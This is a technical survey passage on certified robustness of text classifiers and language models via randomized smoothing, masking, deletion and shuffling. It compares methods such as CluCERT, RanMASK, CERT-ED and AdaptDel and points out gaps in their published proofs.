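*CluCERT*, from December 2025, replaces most of the repair calls with a quick search for synonyms. It works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and CluCERT keeps only a fixed number of the most important ones.
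2. For each copy, CluCERT chooses some of these words at random to keep. It replaces the others with synonyms from WordNet, neighbouring embeddings and specialist word lists.
3. It turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors and discards all copies outside the largest group.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies. From their votes, CluCERT computes a certified radius, which is the number of words an attacker may change without changing the answer.

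Producing and classifying 1,000 copies of a text this way was about 6.8 times as fast as with self-denoising. The certification tests used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model available only through an API. They covered 2,000 texts each from SST-2, AG News and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), at 95% confidence and with 1,000 copies per text, or two million per dataset. The table gives the average radius, measured in words.

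| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders only | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only about a tenth of a word to the average radius. CluCERT also did better under attack in separate tests on Vicuna. On AG News, TextBugger succeeded against it 29.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against placeholders alone. Unlike the radii, these attack results don't depend on the proof.

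### Why CluCERT's radii are not certificates

The proof in *CluCERT* accounts for the random choice of words to keep, but not for the other steps that depend on the input. Let p be the winning category's share of the votes in a task with two categories, and let Δ be the probability that a random copy keeps at least one of the attacker's words. CluCERT certifies the answer if

p − γΔ > 0.5,

where γ, between 0 and 1, represents how often keeping one of those words changes the answer.

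CluCERT's synonym step breaks the main assumption of its proof. The proof assumes that if CluCERT replaces the word the attacker changed, the copies of the original and attacked texts are identical. This would be true if a placeholder hid the word and the model filled the gap without seeing it, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the word itself. If the attacker changes "good" to "bad", a copy of the original may contain "fine" where a copy of the attacked text contains "awful". The attacker can therefore influence every copy, not just the share Δ. SAFER also draws synonyms, but it restricts the attacker to a known list, and its proof measures the overlap between the replacement sets of the original word and its substitute.

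CluCERT also estimates γ with the vote share p, which can be too low. The proof defines γ by the worst case over all permitted changes, which is normally 1. According to the appendix, this estimate assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps one of the attacker's words. An attacker would choose the words for which that assumption is least accurate.

Suppose each copy keeps 20% of the words, placeholders hide the rest, and the attacker may change one word, so Δ = 0.2. The vote is 65% positive, including 20 percentage points from copies that show the word "excellent", all of which are positive. If the attacker replaces "excellent" with a word that makes those copies negative, the positive share falls to 45% and the answer changes. CluCERT's test still certifies the text, because 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is above one half. With γ = 1, the result is 0.65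 − 0.2 = 0.45, so the text is correctly left uncertified. Zhang and colleagues base their self-denoising certificates on an earlier method with the same approximation, so those certificates aren't strict proofs either.

Clustering adds another problem, because a small change in the votes can change which group is the largest. Suppose 60% of the copies are positive and form one group, while the negative ones form another. CluCERT keeps only the positive group, so the vote is unanimously positive. If an attack moves 15% of the copies to the other side, the negative group becomes larger and the vote is unanimously negative. The theorem about clustering assumes that clustering raises the winner's share on the original text, but it does not limit how much clustering can change the vote on an attacked text.

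The radius also applies to the shortened text from step 1, but a real attacker edits the full text. Suppose CluCERT shortens "Today the plot seemed dull but the acting superb" to "plot dull acting superb". If the attacker changes "Today" to "Sadly", the ranking might drop "acting" and give "sadly plot dull superb", so one edit would change three of the four positions in the shortened text.

The mathematics results suggest that these gaps matter in practice. A radius of 1 means that no change to any single word alters the model's answer. Suppose a problem says that Tom has 3 apples and buys 4 more. Changing the 3 to a 5 changes the correct answer from 7 to 9, but a valid certificate would guarantee that the smoothed model still answers 7, which is now wrong. It's more likely that GPT-3.5 can solve both problems and that the certificate is false.

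CluCERT's radii are therefore estimates of robustness. Turning them into certificates would require filling gaps without using the hidden words, setting γ to 1, counting every copy, and either skipping the shortening step or proving a limit on how much an edit can change that step's result. The method would then amount to self-denoising with a stricter test, and its radii would probably be smaller.

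### Two certificates from 2026

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that judges an image and its accompanying text together. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, uses only its answers, and adds a denoiser for the image. It certifies only "unsafe" verdicts. The smoothed classifier reports an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the input's altered copies (about one in 22,000) get that verdict.

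The certificates are small. The method certified against an average of 3.1 tokens added to the end of the text, counting only the 100 of 400 examples for which at least one of the compared methods certified anything. It certified almost nothing against five or more added tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average was 1.0 for text alone and 0.3 for text and image together. According to the paper, changing one or two tokens often does change the classifier's output, so a better proof could not help much there. A rival method that votes on random parts of the text and image certified none of the examples.

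Computing the full set of guarantees took about 500 seconds per input on one high-end graphics processor, or almost six days for 1,000 inputs. A simplified version took 44 seconds but gave smaller certificates.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Llama-3-8B to judge requests with random tokens hidden. They argue that certification needs this training, because a model that is right on only about half of the copies of a request with tokens hidden gets a radius of zero. The method hides tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, which requires control over its internal computation, so a customer with only an interface to the model couldn't use it.

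Even after the training, the model was less accurate when given fewer tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 68.3% when given 90% of the tokens and 34.2% when given 10%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

The radii that Cheng and colleagues report cannot be valid. In their recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies and could decide the vote. A certificate that holds for any model therefore cannot cover even one change in this setting, yet they report an average radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. The error comes at least partly from their main theorem. If ρ is the share of copies that show none of the attacker's tokens, their proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ.

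### Certifying generated text

A vote needs a limited number of possible answers. If a model writes free text, almost every copy may get a differently worded response, so no response will have a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a second model, the oracle, which sorts the responses into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible commands, or groups of responses with the same meaning.

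The usual proof applies when the list of classes is fixed, because the generator and the oracle together form one classifier. The certificate then guarantees that the oracle's majority verdict stays the same, but not that the wording does or that the oracle is right.

To make a claim about the responses themselves, Seferis and colleagues include the oracle's error rate ε in the bound. They assume two classes and the same error rate in both directions. If q is a lower limit on the share of responses that the oracle puts in the winning class, the true share is at least

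(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.875. The result is higher than q because the oracle wrongly removes more responses from the larger class than it wrongly adds to it. A certifier who assumes too high an error rate would therefore overstate the result. Seferis and colleagues prove that using q itself is safe if q is above 0.5 and the error rate is below 0.5.

This depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose an oracle labels every harmless response correctly but also labels 30% of harmful ones harmless. If only 45% of the responses are harmless, it will label 61.5% of all responses harmless, and the certifier will wrongly report a harmless majority.

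Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image in a prompt, and leave changes to the prompt's words and characters for future work. In principle, SAFER's proof could cover the text as well, but the generator would have to write a full response to every altered copy of the prompt and still respond consistently.

### How many copies are enough?

A model that charges for each query, or takes seconds to respond, makes the usual 5,000 to 100,000 copies impractical. Seferis and colleagues estimate what a certifier loses by using fewer. If most inputs have a winning share above 70%, the average certified distance with n copies, as a fraction of the distance with unlimited copies, is roughly

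1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 for 99.9%. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

The formula was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. The test paired harmful requests with an image and checked whether LLaVA would keep refusing when the image changed. With 100 copies, the average certified distance was about half of that with 10,000 copies, close to the formula's prediction. With 80 to 100 copies, certified accuracy was only about 15% lower than with 10,000.

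LLaVA complied with most copies of one request, so there was no safe majority to certify. Testing a handful of copies is enough to detect such a case and avoid a full run.

Four graphics processors handled up to about 50 copies in 1.6 seconds, almost the same time as a single response took. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

Text classifiers can also be certified with fewer queries. If SAFER used 100 copies instead of 5,000, it would need one-fiftieth of the queries, but its allowance for sampling error would rise from 2.3 to 16.3 percentage points of the vote. In the example with five replaceable words, the correct category would then need 76% of the votes instead of 62%. If every changed word has an overlap of 0.98, the largest possible certificate would shrink from 32 words to 20.

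## What if the attacker is not limited to a known list of synonyms?

Certificates from SAFER and interval bound propagation (IBP) cover only the synonyms in the defender's table. Zeng, Xu and colleagues object in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023) that a defender cannot limit the attacker to such a table. TextFooler selects from up to 50 neighbours for each word. BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate replacements for each sentence, and other attacks misspell words, such as "fo0tba1l" for "football". A larger table wouldn't solve the problem, because no table can list every misspelling.

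RanMASK does not need a list of synonyms. It randomly hides most of the words in each copy of the text, so most copies also hide the attacker's words, whatever they are.

### Hiding the attacker's words

RanMASK hides words by replacing them with the placeholder that BERT-like models learn to fill in during pre-training, then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the masked copies.

The ten-word headline "Shares of the airline rose sharply after strong summer bookings" has 45 possible copies if each copy shows two words and hides eight. Changing one word to anything at all affects only the nine copies that show it. Changing two words affects 17 copies, and changing three affects 24. If the base classifier labels 41 of the 45 copies as business news, at least 41 − 17 = 24 copies keep that label after any two changes, which is still a majority. Three changes affect more than half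 of the copies, so no certificate is possible even if the original vote was unanimous.

In general, let the text have h words, let each copy show k of them, and let the attacker change d. A random copy hides all the changed words with probability

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If Δ is 1 minus this probability, an attack can lower the winner's share p by at most Δ, so the answer is certified if

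p − Δ > 0.5.

The formula depends only on the length of the text, the number of visible words and the number of changes, not on the replacement words.

This is the same argument as SAFER's overlap bound. In a long text, masking 90% of the words has about the same effect as giving every word an overlap of 0.9. SAFER can certify whole reviews because many words have an overlap of exactly 1, but no word does under RanMASK. To certify 30 changed words in a 200-word review, RanMASK could show the classifier only four words in each masked copy.

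### Accuracy against certificate size

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which they trained on masked texts. They report the median certificate, meaning the number of changed words that the method can certify for at least half of the articles. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, repeated the test at three masking rates. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who applied IBP to text.)

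| Words masked | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certificate, as reported | Corrected median | Median in the CERT-ED tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The reported medians appear to be one word too high. With 40% of the words masked, a single changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so the bound cannot certify even one change. The published procedure raises d until the test fails and then returns that d, the first number of changes it could not certify. Subtracting one gives the corrected column, which agrees with the CERT-ED tests at all three rates. The same correction reduces the best median on SST from two words to one.

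Masking more words still trades accuracy for a larger certificate. Raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by about five points and increases the median certificate from zero to four words.

Even the corrected medians aren't strict certificates, because RanMASK subtracts pΔ instead of Δ. Self-denoising and CluCERT later adopted the same approximation. For a 43-word article with four visible words per copy and 88% of the votes for the winner, the approximate test certifies five changed words, one more than the strict test.

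### What masking destroys

Heavy masking can remove the words that determine the answer. On SST, RanMASK's accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 49.6% with 90% masked, no better than guessing between two categories. Zeng and colleagues explain this with the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". Masking more than half of the words hides "love" in most copies. Accuracy falls less on news articles, because many of their words indicate the topic.

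A strict certificate for even one arbitrary change needs a masking rate above one half. If the word "love" alone decides a review's classification, no method should certify the review against arbitrary changes, because replacing "love" with "hate" should change the classification. Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a change that preserves the meaning, but their bound does not use this condition. A synonym table enforces it, as long as the entries really are synonyms. Dropping the table protects against unforeseen misspellings, but it also requires the classifier to give the same answer after some changes that should alter it.

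In self-denoising, a language model fills in the masked words to recover the lost information. *RobustMask*, from December 2025, applies random masking to search ranking.

### Why attack tests can mislead

The objection to synonym tables is about what a certificate covers, so it doesn't imply that SAFER does worse than RanMASK against attacks that ignore its synonym table. Zeng and colleagues tested both defences on AG News with BERT, against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. They combined the copies either by counting votes or by averaging the model's raw scores. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

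| Method | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 5.6 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| SAFER, votes | 78.6 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| SAFER, average scores | 26.1 | 29.0 | 31.9 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked, votes | 51.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked, average scores | 47.3 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked, votes | 68.6 | 63.0 | 77.1 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked, average scores | 13.2 | 25.6 | 23.4 |

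SAFER had access to TextFooler's synonym table, but it did no worse against DeepWordBug, which uses misspellings that aren't in any synonym table. With voting, SAFER beat RanMASK at 90% masking against all three attacks.

However, voting makes these attacks weaker. They change one word at a time and keep changes that lower the model's score for the correct answer. When nearly all copies agree, a single change barely moves the vote, so the vote does not show which words matter. Averaging the copies' scores still reveals small changes. This explains why RanMASK with only 5% of the words masked looks strong under voting, although it cannot certify robustness to even one changed word. With averaged scores, RanMASK with 90% of the words masked does best against all three attacks.

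### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Inserting a single word breaks RanMASK's proof. Every masked copy of a ten-word headline has ten positions, but masked copies of the headline with an extra word have eleven, so the two texts have no copies in common. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding a blank to the original wherever the attacker inserts a word, but the proof then covers the text with the blank instead of the original. They acknowledge that RanMASK cannot certify against deletions.

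*RS-Del* (2023) solves this by deleting tokens instead of hiding them, and applies the idea to malware detection. *CERT-ED* extends the proof from two categories to any number and uses it for text. It deletes each word independently with probability p and closes the gaps, so a copy doesn't show the original text's length. For example, "not very good" and "not good" can both produce the copy "not good".

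Let g be the winner's lead, that is, its share of the votes minus the runner-up's. The certificate depends on what the attacker does to the original text:

- **Replacing r words.** With probability p^r, a copy loses all the changed words, and the two texts then produce the same copies. An attack can change each category's share by at most 1 − p^r, so the winner keeps its lead if p^r > 1 − g/2.
- **Inserting r words.** With probability p^r, a copy loses all the inserted words, and the original vote applies. In the worst case, all other copies go to the runner-up. The winner keeps its lead if p^r × g > 1 − p^r, which is the same as p^r > 1/(1 + g).
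- **Deleting r words.** With probability p^r, a copy of the original loses the same r words and is distributed like a copy of the attacked text. In the worst case, all the other copies of the original had voted for the winner, so the condition is p^r > 1 − g.

With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote of 90% to 10%, the lead is 0.8. The certificate then covers four replacements, five insertions or 15 deletions. (Huang and colleagues count edits from the altered text to the certified one, so their formulas for insertion and deletion are the other way round.) Replacement has the strictest condition, and they prove that it also covers any mixture of edits. The certified edit distance is therefore

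r = log(1 − g/2) / log p, rounded down.

The edits are counted in words separated by spaces, before the model's tokeniser runs, so the proof works for subword models for the same reason SAFER's does. A misspelling counts as one edit however many characters it changes, while splitting "football" into "foot ball" counts as two.

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words deleted and tested it on five datasets. They used 4,000 copies per certificate and 95% confidence. For each dataset, the table lists clean accuracy in percent, then the median certificate in words, for the setting they highlight.

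| Dataset (average words) | Deleted or masked | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 80% | 94.8 | 93.9 / 2 | 93.3 / 2 |
| IMDB (231) | 90% | 93.5 | 86.9 / 2 | 88.3 / 2 |
| SpamAssassin, emails (228) | 90% | 98.0 | 97.7 / 6 | 97.8 / 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2 | 97.9 / 6 | 98.3 / 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2 | 90.1 / 7 | 92.1 / 8 |

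The medians are nearly the same, but CERT-ED's certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. Its accuracy is also higher on the four datasets with longer texts. Huang and colleagues suggest that many placeholders confuse the model. On IMDB, masking 95% of the words reduced accuracy to 50.0%, while deleting 95% left it at 85.6%. On AG News, where the texts are short, masking has an advantage because it preserves the positions of the visible words.

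Certificate size depends more on the task than on the length of the text. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails are about equally long, but the median certificate is two edits for the reviews and six for the emails. With 99% of the words deleted, leaving about two words of an average email, the spam filter was still 84.2% accurate and had a median certificate of 25 edits. At the same deletion rate, accuracy on AG News was 25%, no better than guessing among its four topics.

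Deletion also speeds up voting because it shortens the copies. CERT-ED was about three times as fast as RanMASK, which affected the attack tests because they had a ten-minute limit per text. Under Clare, an attack that can insert words, accuracy on AG News was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK. But Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK, so it tested CERT-ED more thoroughly.

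### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

A fixed deletion rate may leave too little of a short text and more than necessary of a long one. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2025, raises the rate with length. For a text of n words, the rate in their main experiments is

the larger of 0.9 and 1 − k/n,

where k is a tenth of the dataset's average length, rounded down. For IMDB, k is 23. A 230-word review has a deletion rate of 90%, and a 460-word review has a rate of 95%. Both keep 23 words on average, but a unanimous vote certifies up to 13 replacements in the longer review, compared with six in the shorter one.

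This needs a new proof because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate, so the original and attacked texts can produce the same copy with different probabilities. When an attack raises the rate, copies that keep many words become rarer relative to those that keep few. The worst base classifier that fits the observed vote is one that correctly classifies the copies that become rarer. The proof finds this worst case by sorting the copies by how many words they keep. The certifier then checks every way to divide r edits among insertions, deletions and replacements.

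A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep in each group. The next table gives clean accuracy in percent and the mean certified edit distance in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. The Yelp task has five categories, and an ordinary RoBERTa classifies 69.3% of the reviews correctly.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% deleted | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
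|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the mean certificate by 14% to 32% and loses at most 1.6 points of accuracy. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean on SpamAssassin and LUN, but this comparison is less fair because a fixed deletion rate can also be higher than 90%. In the earlier CERT-ED experiments, deleting 95% of the words from every text gave a median certificate of ten edits on both datasets, with accuracies of 97.8% and 96.1%. Means and medians aren't directly comparable, but much of AdaptDel+'s gain probably comes from deleting more words.

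AdaptDel+ took 1.8 seconds to certify an IMDB review using 5,000 copies in total, compared with 3.3 seconds for CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds for RanMASK.

These edit distances are much larger than the one or two character edits that Lipschitz certificates cover for convolutional networks, although the edits here are to whole words rather than characters. On IMDB, two or three edits are still few for a review of over 200 words.

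### Shuffled words and noisy embeddings

Moving one word takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so edit distance is a poor measure of reordering. *Text-CRS* handles reordering by shuffling the words at random. If the shuffle covers the whole text, every ordering of the same words produces the same shuffled copies with the same probabilities. The overlap is then exactly 1, so no reordering can change the vote.

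The drawback is that the smoothed classifier ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". On IMDB, this did almost no harm. BERT's certified accuracy with the whole text shuffled was 91.8%, compared with 91.5% clean accuracy after normal training.

For insertions, *Text-CRS* combines shuffling with noise on the embeddings. It treats a text as a fixed-length list of vectors. Inserting a word pushes out the last vector, which may be padding, so it is equivalent to replacing that vector and then moving the replacement to the right place. The method shuffles the list and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every vector. The guarantee for noisy images then applies to the replacement. If all 100,000 randomised copies of a text receive the same label, the prediction is certified with 99.9% confidence against a total change in the vectors of up to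 about 3.8σ.

This step is not purely black-box, because the certifier has to pass noisy vectors to the network, which a text-only interface doesn't allow. The rest of the network can remain unknown, but the size of a certified insertion now depends on the model's embeddings and on its tokeniser, since a word that splits into three pieces adds three vectors. SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED avoid both problems because they alter the text itself.

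*CERT-ED* argues that the *Text-CRS* certificates for insertion and deletion don't cover even one arbitrary edit in texts of more than two words. The published limit on reordering shows how this can happen. For an input of n words, the distances that all the words move can add up to at most n places. Inserting a word at the start of a ten-word input moves the new word nine places and nine other words one place each, for a total of 18, which exceeds the limit of ten.

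With a full shuffle, this limit is unnecessary because word order doesn't affect the vote. Only the limit on the vectors matters, and it could allow an insertion if the new word's vector is close enough to the one it replaces. The paper reports certified accuracies of 84.0% to 90.8% for insertions on IMDB with BERT. Like its synonym scores, these count certificates of any size, so they don't show how many reviews are safe against even one inserted word.

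### Structure in the edits instead of the model

All these methods need a random alteration that gives the original and attacked texts enough copies in common, and the certifier must be able to calculate or bound that overlap. Each type of edit needs its own alteration:

| Attacker's edits | Random alteration | Overlap | What the defender must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Replace words from fixed sets | Product of the words' overlaps | The synonym table |
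| Any change to d words | Hide all but k words | C(h − d, k) / C(h, k) | At most d changes, same length |
| r replacements, insertions or deletions | Delete each word with probability p | At least p^r in the more probable direction | At most r edits |
| Any reordering | Shuffle the whole text | 1 | The same words |
| Changes to embeddings | Add Gaussian noise | Depends on distance and σ | A maximum distance, and access to the embeddings |

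For deletion smoothing, the overlap is measured among copies of the longer text, or of either text if their lengths are equal.

The proofs don't depend on the model's layers, but they hold only under the assumptions in the last column. IBP also needs a precise description of the permitted edits, but it can use the network's weights to show that a particular edit has little effect.

The assumptions also make the certificates hard to rank. SAFER certified 87% of IMDB reviews against changes to every word, provided that each replacement came from its synonym table, so its certificate does not cover a single typo. CERT-ED certified at least half of the reviews against any two edits, including misspellings and insertions, but its median certificate does not cover an attacker who replaces ten words with listed synonyms.

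Paraphrasing is harder for both kinds of defence to handle. Rewriting one sentence can take more edits than CERT-ED usually certifies, and the changes need not follow a synonym table. A defender could have a language model paraphrase the text at random and take a vote over the classifier's predictions on the paraphrases. But to certify that vote, the defender would need to know how often the original and attacked texts lead to the same paraphrases. That depends on how the language model's output probabilities change with its input, so the defender would need a guarantee about the internal behaviour of another large network.
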